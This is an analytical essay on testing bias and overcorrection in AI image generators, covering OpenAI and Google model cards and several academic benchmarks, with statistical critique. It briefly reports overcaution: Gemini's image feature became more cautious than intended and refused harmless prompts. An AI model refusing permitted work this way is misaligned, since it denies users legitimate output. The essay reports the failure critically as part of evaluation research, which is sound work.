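OpenAI could have scored images, because it did so for other risks in the same document. Staff ran 500 synthetic prompts to test whether DALL·E 3 would depict public figures. A classifier picked out the images with faces, GPT-4 identified the people, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version. OpenAI also had a way to label demographics, because it had analysed the perceived race, age and gender of people in images from its early trial.

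A second public-figure test shows how refusals affect such results. OpenAI ran the launch version on 500 real requests from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. Public figures appeared for 0.7% of the requests, but the system refused or blocked 62.8%. Among the requests that returned an image, the rate was about 1.9% (author's calculation). A refusal counts as a success when the aim is to avoid depicting a politician, but it would be a failure in a test of whether "a doctor" returns a fair mix of people, so the tester would have to report refusals separately.

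The card reports that the rate of unrequested sexual imagery on a set of risky prompts "dropped to 0.7%" at launch. It doesn't give the earlier rate, so readers can judge the remaining problem but not the size of the improvement.

The most thorough comparison in the card concerns the classifier that detects racy images. OpenAI improved it in steps and scored each step on the same sets of images. One set contained 64 racy images that were especially hard to detect, many with only a small offensive area. The original classifier caught one of the 64 and the final one caught 50. On a different set, the share of harmless images wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, so the better detection didn't come from flagging everything.

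But the card doesn't split the false alarms by gender, which is the result most relevant to bias. If harmless pictures of women set off the classifier more often than harmless pictures of men, the system would alter or block more pictures of women. This was a known risk, because an earlier OpenAI filter had removed a disproportionate number of images of women from DALL·E 2's training data.

### Demographic results disappear from the cards

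The 2025 comparison of DALL·E 3 with 4o came closer to a sound test, because OpenAI labelled the people in the images and published both systems' results. But it didn't include a prompt count or margins of error. It also compared two different models, so it couldn't show whether a particular fix had caused the improvement.

The next cards, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026), don't fill those gaps because neither contains any demographic results. Both report tests of whether prompts written to provoke forbidden images succeed. The 2.5 card's hate category doesn't measure demographic bias, since a generator could get a perfect score on it and still draw every doctor as a man.

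OpenAI may still have run the same demographic test on every version and kept the results private. It hasn't dropped the subject from its publications, since OpenAI (2026) included a section on demographic performance in its November model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. But without published results, customers can't tell from the two image cards whether the male skew that OpenAI acknowledged in 4o grew or shrank.

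The products are also changing quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), version 2.6 came out on 4 November, eight weeks after 2.5, and people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes the new version's system card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and the provenance of images. That description is too general to show whether the evaluations include demographic ones.

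### What the 2026 cards show about method

The cards for 2.0 and 2.5 show why both versions need the same test. In April, OpenAI reported that 27 of the 3,112 images (0.87%) from Images 2.0 in standard mode broke the rules and escaped the filters. In September, when it used Images 2.0 as the baseline for 2.5, it reported a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, almost twice as high.

The prompts, grading, definitions or filters may have changed between the two tests. The September test, which ran both versions on the same prompts, suggests that OpenAI's new model is safer. Comparing the 2.5 model called Sunburst, at 1.09%, with the April figure would suggest the opposite. Demographic scores from different cards also can't be safely compared unless the developer has kept the test the same.

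The September card also handles uncertainty better than any of OpenAI's bias results. It uses McNemar's test, a paired test that takes the prompts on which the two versions differ and checks how evenly they split between the versions. A more uneven split is harder to explain by chance.

By this test, the fall in unsafe images from 1.64% to 1.09% was not statistically significant, and OpenAI noted that the same was true of every difference in the share of unsafe images shown. The significant differences were in how the system avoided showing them. Sunburst produced a safe image for 77.0% of prompts, up from 75.2%, and its filters had to block fewer.

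OpenAI dismissed some small increases in unsafe images as not significant. That is fair only if readers treat small decreases the same way. A result that isn't significant can also mean the test was too small to detect a real change. For extremist content, the published percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.56% to 0% was a difference of one image (author's calculation).

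The card reports 60 comparisons with Images 2.0 and marks 12 as significant, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If the versions were identical, about three would be marked significant by chance. Some of the 12 also overlap, because a system that makes more safe images usually has fewer images to block, and the card counts both changes separately.

None of these problems would prevent OpenAI from using the same test for bias. Suppose it ran 100 under-specified prompts on an old and a new version, made 20 images per prompt and recorded whether each prompt produced both men and women. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that did so only with the new version, and $c$ the number that did so only with the old one. When $b$ and $c$ differ, the probability of a split at least this uneven, if neither version is better, is

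$$P = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

In the 2025 comparison, the share of prompts for individuals that produced both genders rose from 35% with DALL·E 3 to 46% with 4o. With 100 prompts, several patterns would produce that rise (author's calculations):

| Mixed only with the new version, $b$ | Mixed only with the old version, $c$ | Net gain | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
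| 15 | 4 | 11 prompts | 0.02 |
| 30 | 19 | 11 prompts | 0.15 |

The first pattern would be fairly good evidence of an improvement and the second would be weak evidence, although the headline percentages are identical. A developer would only need to publish $b$ and $c$ for readers to tell the patterns apart, and could do so without revealing anything about the prompts.

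## Tests for overcorrection and other side effects

A test that counts how many prompts produce both men and women scores variety as success. That is reasonable for a prompt like "a doctor", but variety is an error for "the founding fathers". A test made up only of under-specified prompts can't detect that error.

A test that uses only prompts that leave gender open can favour the cruder of two fixes. Suppose one product adds a random gender to every prompt about people, so half of its doctors and half of its popes are women. A second product adds a gender only when it judges that the prompt leaves gender open, but it wrongly skips one open prompt in ten. It draws all popes as men, yet it scores lower than the first product on open prompts. A developer who chose between them on that score would release the first product, despite its errors on popes.

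Adding a few historical prompts doesn't help much if the tester averages the results for all prompts together. With 95 open prompts and 5 historical ones, the first product still gets at least 95% of the set right. The tester has to report results for the two kinds of prompt separately.

### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The app also often failed to produce images of white people when users asked for them, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Google then stopped the app from generating any images of people.

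Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the problems with Gemini's image generation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as "football players", but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

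The two failures need different tests. Prompts with a known right answer would expose the first. A tester has to count refusals to catch the second, and continue after launch, because the model became more cautious over time. Raghavan didn't describe how the tuning worked or what Google had tested before release.

He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "robust evals and red-teaming". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for prompts that produce bad output.

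### What Google published when images of people returned

Pichai spoke of a relaunch within weeks, but it took six months. Google announced it on 28 August, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). The feature was available first to paying subscribers, in English only, and 9to5Google reported its extension to free users in early 2025. Google's announcement, *New in Gemini* (2024), mentioned "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles" but gave no results.

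Google did publish results for the new underlying model in a technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024). A team separate from the developers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions, and programs labelled the people in them.

| Share of images | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1–3 on the Monk scale (lightest) | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
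| Skin tones 9–10 (darkest) | 0% | 0.3% |
| Women, where the gender was clear | 30% | 36% |
| Under 35, among women | 94% | 86% |
| Under 35, among men | 64% | 60% |

The mix became more varied in every row, though the darkest skin tones remained almost absent. In a second test, which used general prompts for people, the share of prompts whose images all showed the same gender fell from 50% to 15.5%.

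These tests use under-specified prompts, so they don't address what went wrong in February. For that, Google relied on a qualitative investigation that included checking for mismatches between the images and historically or culturally defined groups. Google published the result in one sentence: "This testing found the model matched user expected behavior." It didn't publish the prompts, the number of images, or a comparison with Imagen 2.

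The tests also covered only the model, with product testing to follow. Raghavan had blamed the failure on tuning for the Gemini app, which ran on Imagen 2. In Google's tests, Imagen 2 gave people the lightest skin tones 71% of the time, while the app built on it was generating images of Black Founding Fathers. The versions may have differed, but results for the model alone were a poor guide to the product. Google may have tested the relaunched app thoroughly, but neither the announcement nor the technical report contains evidence of this.

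### OpenAI's saturated test

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on 4o image generation includes a test for this kind of failure. It uses prompts that should always produce people with certain attributes, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The people in the images had the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% of the time for 4o. OpenAI wrote that 4o "saturates" the test, meaning that there is almost no room for a better score.

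The test applies only when the user hasn't named the attributes. If someone asks for a Black Founding Father, OpenAI wants the model to draw one. This is sensible, because an inaccurate picture then counts as a fault only if the user didn't ask for it.

OpenAI published neither the full list of prompts nor the number of images. Reliably telling 92% from 97% would take about 320 independent images per model (author's calculation). The missing 3% may come from labelling errors rather than the generator. The best labelling program in Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test labelled race correctly 95.7% of the time, so a perfect generator judged by it would have scored about 96%.

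The mix of prompts also matters. DALL·E 3 drew white people in 90% of its images of individuals, and a generator with that default will draw the Founding Fathers correctly even if it doesn't respond to the historical setting. Only prompts whose correct answer differs from the default, like the one for an Indian person, can show that it does. A test set made up mostly of white historical figures would still catch a fix like Gemini's, but a model with no fix would also score well on it.

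A saturated test can't show which of two good models is better, but it can still reveal that a later version has become worse, for example if its score fell from 97% to 85%. That requires repeating the test on every release, and the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include it.

A score near the maximum also reflects how easy the test is as much as how good the model is. DALL·E 3, which scored 92% on this test, did much worse on a set of less famous historical scenes.

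### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

DoFaiR is a benchmark of 756 groups of people in historical events. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it to measure how adding a general request for diversity to a historical prompt affects accuracy. They couldn't include Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate images of people.

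GPT-4o proposed the events and the groups involved, such as the participants in a battle or congress. A program then retrieved Wikipedia passages about each group, and GPT-4o used them to label which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two volunteers checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct, so the answer key contains some errors.

Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group with a plain prompt, then with each of two added instructions. One was "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other raised the possibility that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their gender or race. FairFace labelled the faces. The most informative score compares the groups in each image with those in the record:

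$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly left out}}{\text{all groups in the label set}}$$

The label set has seven racial groups. An image that shows only white people at an event where everyone was East Asian is wrong about two of them, white and East Asian, so it still scores 71%.

| DALL·E 3, race | Accuracy | Excess groups, as a share of the seven |
|---|---|---|
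| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| First diversity instruction | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Second diversity instruction | 56.4% | 31.0% |

The average image had errors for about 2.5 of the seven racial groups with the plain prompt and about 3.0 with the instructions (author's calculations). Some of these errors are probably FairFace's, since it has many chances to mislabel a face in a crowd as Latino or Middle Eastern. Others may come from DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, so the plain prompt isn't a baseline free of intervention. But Stable Diffusion, which doesn't rewrite prompts, had a similar accuracy of about 64% with the plain prompt, which fell to 61% and 59% with the instructions.

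The paper's headline figures look more dramatic. It reports an 11.03% fall in accuracy, which appears to be relative, since accuracy for DALL·E 3 fell by about 7 to 9 percentage points. It also reports a 181.66% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity. That figure averages four relative increases: 50% and 63% for race, and 309% and 305% for gender (author's calculation). The gender increases are so large because DALL·E 3's divergence started low, at 5.2%, and rose to about 21%.

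One of those gender results is doubtful because all four of DALL·E 3's gender scores for the first instruction match Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Without that result, the average increase is 139%. The fall in racial accuracy doesn't depend on it.

Increasing diversity didn't always reduce accuracy. The instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about a third of all cases. In the other cases where diversity increased, accuracy stayed the same or improved.

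Strictly speaking, the generator followed the prompt. The experiment is best understood as simulating a product that adds the same sentence to every request without the user's knowledge. It doesn't show how often a product that adds the sentence case by case would depict history inaccurately.

Wan and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a language model reads Wikipedia passages about who took part and adds the facts to the prompt before DALL·E 3 generates the image. This raised racial accuracy under the two instructions to 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than with the plain prompt. Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. In some cases its output correctly stated that only men had been present, then laid out a plan to change that to satisfy the request for diversity.

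The remedy had an advantage in this test because it searched Wikipedia with the same kinds of queries that had produced the answer key. A misleading passage could therefore introduce the same mistake into both the remedy's output and the answer key. Since every prompt was historical, the results don't show whether the remedy would preserve variety for a prompt like "a doctor".

### Refusals

Tests of accuracy don't measure refusals of harmless prompts, which were the second half of Gemini's failure. OpenAI's 2025 addendum measures wrongful refusals, but not as part of its bias tests. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the rules, 4o's filters avoided wrongful refusals 94.1% of the time. When OpenAI also let the chat model decline requests, that figure fell to 85.6%, while the share of safe outcomes rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%. On prompts meant to resemble real use,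 the chat model's refusals made almost no difference, lowering the rate of avoiding wrongful refusals from 99.6% to 99.3%.

These results aren't broken down by the people requested, so they couldn't reveal a product that drew "a Black teacher" but refused "a white teacher". A tester could detect this by running pairs of prompts that differ in one word and comparing how often each prompt gets a picture. The same comparison would work for Smith and colleagues' disability example.

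### BiasIG: eight models and three fixes

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest test to combine under-specified and specified prompts. Its 47,040 prompts cover 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation and 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as rich and poor. About a tenth leave sex, race and age open ("a nurse"), and the rest state one of them ("a male nurse"). The researchers generated eight images per prompt and labelled them with a vision-language model that had agreed with human annotators 97.9% of the time on 1,000 generated images.

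For under-specified prompts, the score compares the generated shares $p$ with reference shares $q$, which come from US labour statistics for sex and age in occupations and from world population data for most other cases:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|} + 1\right)$$

The score is multiplied by 100, so a perfect match scores 100. For specified prompts, the score is the percentage of images that match the request. The scores for specified prompts below come from *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of BiasIG that reports the same results for the other columns. BiasIG therefore describes models from 2024 and before, despite its later date.

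| Model | Under-specified prompts | Specified prompts | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.64 | 87.91 | 64.03 |
| with Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | Not tested | 58.34 |
| with PreciseDebias | 93.44 | Not tested | 57.59 |
| with Finetune Fair Diffusion | 92.29 | Not tested | 55.92 |
| SDXL | 89.32 | 92.53 | 62.51 |
| SDXL Turbo | 87.81 | 88.99 | 62.60 |
| LCM-SDXL | 86.87 | 88.90 | 62.84 |
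| SDXL Lightning | 85.76 | 87.33 | 65.73 |
| PixArt-Σ | 82.35 | 95.67 | 64.85 |
| Stable Cascade | 88.91 | 87.25 | 65.24 |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.79 | 92.28 | 65.35 |

PixArt-Σ is the worst of these on under-specified prompts and the best on specified ones, which is a good argument for testing both.

The scores in the first column are less reassuring than they look. They can't fall below 50, because shares can't be negative. If the reference is an even split, a generator that draws only men scores 85.4, and one that draws 80% men scores 92.9. A perfectly balanced generator would average about 97.5, because eight images rarely split evenly (author's calculations). A difference of a few points is therefore large. Luo and colleagues describe PreciseDebias as a 7.8% improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it roughly halved the distance from a perfect score.

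The gap in the second column is more serious for a study of side effects. All three fixes are aimed at under-specified prompts, and Luo and colleagues didn't test them on specified ones. Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias both add attributes to the prompt, so it would be useful to know whether "a male nurse" still produces a man. Luo and colleagues could have tested this with more than 40,000 of the benchmark's prompts.

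When prompts specified each spouse's race, all eight models without fixes failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife", although they could mostly draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. A fix that rewrites prompts to vary the race of couples would run into the same failure.

Changing one attribute can also shift another. When Luo and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo for "tennis player", 50.9% of the people were women. Adding a race to the prompt changed the share:

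| Race added to the prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| White | 56.3% |
| Black | 40.0% |
| East Asian | 35.3% |
| South Asian | 21.9% |

If a developer corrected a racial skew by adding each of these four races to a quarter of the prompts, women's share would fall from 51% to 38% (author's calculation), so the fix for race would create a gender bias. This calculation covers one prompt on one model, and Luo and colleagues didn't measure the effect in the three fixes they tested. But it shows that a tester should measure sex, race and age together even when the fix concerns only one of them.

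Speeding up a model can also have side effects. SDXL Turbo, LCM-SDXL and SDXL Lightning are distilled versions of SDXL, trained to imitate it in fewer steps. All three scored lower than SDXL on both kinds of prompt. Because they come from the same model, this doesn't prove that distillation always increases bias, but a developer who fixes a large model and then releases a distilled version should test that version too.

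### Does the manifestation factor separate ignorance from discrimination?

The last column in the BiasIG table is meant to show what kind of bias a model has. Luo and colleagues call the bias "ignorance" when a model draws the same group whatever the prompt, and "discrimination" when it links favourable words to privileged groups and unfavourable words to others. The distinction is useful because a model that draws only men needs a different remedy from one that draws rich men and poor women.

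The calculation takes a favourable prompt and its opposite. Let $p$ and $q$ be a group's generated shares for "rich" and "poor", and $p'$ and $q'$ the reference shares. The size of the deviation is

$$\alpha = k\left[(p-p')^2 + (q-q')^2\right]$$

where $k$ is a weight. The factor starts at 0.5. If the two shares miss the reference in opposite directions, $\alpha$ is added, which counts as discrimination. If they miss in the same direction, $\alpha$ is subtracted, which counts as ignorance. The table applies this to women's share, with a reference of 50% and a weight of 1 (author's calculations).

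| Women among the rich | Women among the poor | Change in the factor | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.32 | Ignorance |
| 10% | 90% | +0.32 | Discrimination |
| 90% | 10% | +0.32 | Discrimination |
| 10% | 49% | −0.16 | Ignorance |
| 10% | 51% | +0.16 | Discrimination |

The first two rows fit the names. The third is a reversed stereotype, with rich women and poor men, and it gets the same result as the stereotype. The formula therefore detects an association between gender and wealth but not whether that association favours the privileged group, so a fix that overcorrected would get the same result as one that did nothing.

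The generators in the last two rows are almost identical. Both show about five times as many women among the poor as among the rich, but one is classified as ignorant and the other as discriminatory because a two-point difference in one share puts them on opposite sides of the reference line.

The factor also moves towards 0.5 whenever deviations shrink, whatever kind of bias remains. All three fixes brought it closer to 0.5, and Luo and colleagues conclude that effective fixes reduce the tendency to discriminate. With PreciseDebias, the factor's distance from 0.5 fell by 46% and the distance from a perfect score on under-specified prompts fell by 51%. A bias that shrank without changing in kind would produce roughly this result. Dividing the discrimination total by the sum of both totals would separate the kind of bias from its amount.

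Anyone who reuses the measure should also check the signs. In *BIGbench* and its first version, *FAIntbench* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the printed formula adds where the explanation subtracts, which would swap the two labels. *BiasIG* corrects the formula.

### Is 76% women an overcorrection?

Overcorrection is easy to recognise when the facts rule out a result, as with a female pope. It is harder when a fix pushes a skew past the target. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025), the authors generated 50 images for each of 30 professions with each model and labelled them by hand. For "a scientist", DALL·E 3 drew 76% women. The other three models drew far fewer:

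| Model | Women | Gap from equal shares | Gap from women's 30% share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 0% | −50 points | −30 points |
| SDXL | 4% | −46 points | −26 points |
| Emu (Meta) | 32% | −18 points | +2 points |
| DALL·E 3 | 76% | +26 points | +46 points |

There is a good case that DALL·E 3 overcorrected. It showed too many women by either reference, and women were the majority in 28 of the 30 professions. They made up 82% of surgeons and 73% of pilots, although only about 6% of real airline pilots are women. The cause can be seen in the rewritten prompts that OpenAI's API returned, one of which had changed "A Doctor" to a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic.

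One argument against calling this overcorrection is that nothing in the prompt "a scientist" makes a woman the wrong answer. If the target is equal shares of men and women, DALL·E 3 was also closer to it than either Stable Diffusion model, so a customer might reasonably prefer it. Someone who thinks that pictures elsewhere show too few women scientists might even want a surplus here to compensate. The link between gender and job had also nearly disappeared in DALL·E 3's pictures. The paper's averages imply that about 84% of its nurses were women (author's calculation), almost the same as for surgeons. DALL·E 3 tended to draw women whatever the job, while the Stable Diffusion models drew every nurse as a woman and nearly every surgeon as a man.

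On balance, the outputs were overcorrected, because the surplus of women extended even to nursing, where a fix for stereotypes should have added men. It is less certain that the fix itself overcorrected, because Hammad and Sowah had no results from DALL·E 3 without prompt rewriting for comparison. They tried adding "don't modify the prompt in any way", but the system rewrote the prompt anyway, so only OpenAI could have made the comparison.

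The rewritten prompts may also introduce gender stereotypes, which counting women would not reveal. The woman doctor has "gentle concern and genuine compassion" on her face, while a man from another rewrite has "a glint of determination in his eyes". Two prompts can't establish a pattern, but a tester could check hundreds of them for such differences without generating any images.

Hammad and Sowah's result adds to the conflicting figures for DALL·E 3, which drew 86% men in OpenAI's 2025 test. The disagreement matters because OpenAI counted 4o's rise from 14% to 21% women as progress, but a product that already drew 76% women would have needed to draw fewer to improve.

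## Whether a fix holds outside the test conditions

The conflicting figures for DALL·E 3 can all be right, because each describes only the prompts and version tested. How the tester chose the prompts determines whether a result also applies to untested prompts.

Suppose a developer draws $n$ requests at random from its logs and counts how often the product fails some criterion, such as producing both men and women in 20 images. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the observed failure rate is within

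$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the rate for all the requests in the logs. For 1,000 requests and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The developer doesn't have to guess what people type, because the random draw takes care of that. But outsiders rarely have the logs, and the result covers only the period in which people made those requests.

A hand-made list of occupations isn't drawn from real use. A fix that works for 90 of the 100 occupations on a list will still fail half the time in practice if the other ten account for half of what users ask for. Adding more images per occupation makes the result for the list more precise but doesn't show how often users ask for each occupation.

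Neither method puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the worst prompts. If 1,000 random requests produce no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so a rate of 0.3% would still mean 12 million failures a week (author's calculation). They could all come from one kind of request, such as prompts in a particular language.

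Researchers can change one condition of the original test at a time and check whether the fix still works. This is easiest with open models, because anyone can run the original and fixed versions on the same prompts with the same settings.

### The guidance scale

Many generators have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the image is pushed to match the prompt. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

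$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished image, $c$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $w$ the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w = 1$ the model uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses $w = 7.5$ by default.

Exaggerating the effect of the prompt can also exaggerate the stereotypes attached to it. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of men and women for an empty prompt, and "a manager" fits its pictures of men 1.5 times as well as its pictures of women. In an idealised version of guidance, a scale of $w$ raises that ratio to the power $w$. Men would then make up 60% of the managers at a scale of 1, 84% at 4 and 94% at 7 (author's calculation).

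Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total bias into two parts. If $Q_w$ is a group's share at scale $w$, $T$ is the target share, and the developer fitted the fix at scale $r$, then

$$Q_w - T = (Q_w - Q_r) + (Q_r - T)$$

The first term on the right is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. The guidance bias is zero by definition at the scale where the developer fitted the fix, so a tester who uses only that scale can't detect it.

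Kim and colleagues tested two existing fixes for Stable Diffusion 1.5, both fitted at a guidance scale of 7.5, at five scales from 2.5 to 12.5. For each of 33 occupations, they made 100 images per scale, repeated the test with three seeds, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest shares of women across the scales. The gap averaged 13.2 percentage points for Unified Concept Editing, which edits the layers that let the prompt's words influence the picture, and 19.3 points for a method that fine-tunes the model. A 19-point gap could mean that women appear in 50% of an occupation's images at one scale and 31% at another.

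Some of that difference is chance. If the true share were 50% at every scale and each measurement used 100 independent images, the highest and lowest of five measurements would still differ by about 12 percentage points on average (author's calculation). Reusing the same starting noise at every scale would reduce this, since the images would then vary together.

The stronger evidence is that changing only the guidance step narrowed the differences. Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, shifts the empty prompt towards "male" or "female" by an amount chosen to keep the shares steady. It reduced the average difference from 13.2 to 7.6 points for Unified Concept Editing and from 19.3 to 9.4 for fine-tuning. Fitting the original fixes over several scales, or separately for each scale, worked less well.

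StayFair is also less effective on prompts it hasn't seen. The results above come from searching for the best nudge for each prompt. For new prompts, a version that needs less computation makes ten images and looks up a nudge that worked for similar prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, the difference between scales was 9.9 points without StayFair, 8.6 with the lookup and 7.8 with the full search.

Changing the scale also affects some occupations more than others. In the unmodified FLUX.2, raising it increased the majority gender's share in 96% of tests of male-majority occupations, but in only 40% of tests of female-majority ones. Kim and colleagues argue that the model's prediction for an empty prompt leans female, so moving away from it pushes images towards men. The imbalance shrank when they nudged the empty prompt towards "male", which supports their explanation. A tester who tried several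 scales with only "a nurse" could easily miss the effect.

### Auditing many scales at lower cost

Testing every scale directly takes a lot of computing. In September 2026, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proposed replacing most of the image generation with a small simulator. For one prompt, the method works as follows:

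1. Generate images from 1,000 seeds at each of six scales (0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9). After every step, have CLIP score how masculine the unfinished picture looks, from 0 to 1. Each image becomes a short series of numbers.
2. Train a small model on the series from 800 of the seeds. It learns to predict the next score from the scale and up to 25 earlier scores, including how much the next score varies by chance.
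3. Check the simulator against real images from the other 200 seeds, at eight scales that it never saw in training (from 2 to 20).
4. Simulate 1,000 final scores for each scale in the audit, and find the scale at which the average is furthest from 0.5.
5. Put a margin of error around that largest gap and compare it with a tolerance fixed in advance, here 0.10. If the whole interval is below the tolerance, the model passes. If the whole interval is above it, the model fails, and otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

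With $K$ scales and $N$ simulated scores per scale, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

The margin for all $K$ scales is slightly wider than the margin for a single scale because it has to hold for all of them at once. It doesn't cover any scale left out of the audit.

Rahman and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, using an $\alpha$ of 0.10. The table gives the interval for the largest gap:

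| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468, fail | 0.162–0.263, fail |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506, fail | 0.338–0.439, fail |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168, inconclusive | 0.041–0.142, inconclusive |

StayFair roughly halved the gap for lawyers but still failed. This is consistent with its purpose, because it corrects the guidance and leaves the model's own bias in place.

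The simulator's error was the average amount by which its scores would have to move to match the real ones. Across three prompts and eight scales, it ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. In 18 of the 24 combinations, it was no larger than the difference chance could plausibly produce between two samples of real images.

The intervals in the table don't account for this error. That makes little difference to the standard model's results for lawyers and librarians, which are far above the tolerance. It matters more to the results for scientists, where the simulator was off by as much as 0.093, almost as large as the tolerance. Simulating more scores would narrow the intervals without making the simulator more accurate.

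How much time the simulator saves also depends on how often the tester uses it. A simulated score takes 0.26 seconds and a real image takes 5.04, so the simulator is 19.4 times as fast. But building and checking it takes 7,600 real images per prompt, while testing eight scales directly with 1,000 images each takes 8,000 (author's calculation). The method therefore saves very little on a single audit of eight scales, but much more if the tester adds dozens of other scales. Each new prompt needs a new simulator, and a new version of the model probably does too.

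Outsiders can't use the method on a hosted product without help, because it needs the unfinished images. Rahman and colleagues propose that the developer supply these images and the auditor build the simulator.

### New occupations, new wording and several people

Researchers often develop a fix on a few occupations and test it on others. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) alters the list of numbers that represents the prompt to remove information that distinguishes demographic groups. The researchers tuned the method on 20 occupations and tested it on 100 others with Stable Diffusion 3. On a scale where 0 means one group only and 1 means equal shares, the gender score rose from 0.167 to 0.56 and the race score from 0.193 to 0.389. For gender, that is like going from a 92–8 split to 72–28.

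The fix clearly carried over to new occupations, though the results were still far from equal shares. They may be closer to the target than they look, because Fu and colleagues made 12 images per prompt. If they scored each prompt separately, even a perfectly balanced generator would average only about 0.77 for gender (author's calculation).

*Embedding Arithmetic* also changes the prompt's representation, by adding a "male" or "female" direction calculated from ten occupations. The researchers then applied it to four new occupations with strong gender stereotypes, making 100 images of each. These are the gender entropies before and after:

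| Occupation | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.10 → 0.99 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.39 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.81 |

The fix worked almost perfectly on FLUX, but on Stable Diffusion the gender split among images of flight attendants was still about 92–8. One likely reason is that the method adds the same amount of "male" or "female" to every prompt, while some occupations need more than others. In a separate experiment on FLUX, it took about twice as much to make an image of a nurse male as to make an image of a carpenter female.

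Two older methods in the same test carried over less evenly. On FLUX, Concept Algebra raised the entropy for mechanics from 0.08 to 0.91 but lowered it for flight attendants from 0.41 to 0.24. DebiasVL also helped with mechanics but did nothing for nurses. Someone who tested either method only on mechanics would have concluded that it worked.

New wording is a separate test from new occupations. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, adjust the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. Their method checks whether the prompt already specifies a gender and, if not, picks one at random and steers the image towards it. They set it up once and then tried it on 13 new templates, with these average distances from a 50% share:

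| Prompts | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a [profession]" | 0.381 → 0.075 | 0.473 → 0.097 |
| Paraphrases | 0.376 → 0.100 | 0.457 → 0.100 |
| Long descriptions | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.444 → 0.049 |
| Several people | 0.262 → 0.045 | 0.295 → 0.155 |

This is good evidence that the fix doesn't depend on one sentence. The weakest result was for pictures of several people made with SANA. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that the method makes one decision for the whole picture, so it can't control two people separately. Even the good result on SDXL is only an average share, so it doesn't show who gets which role.

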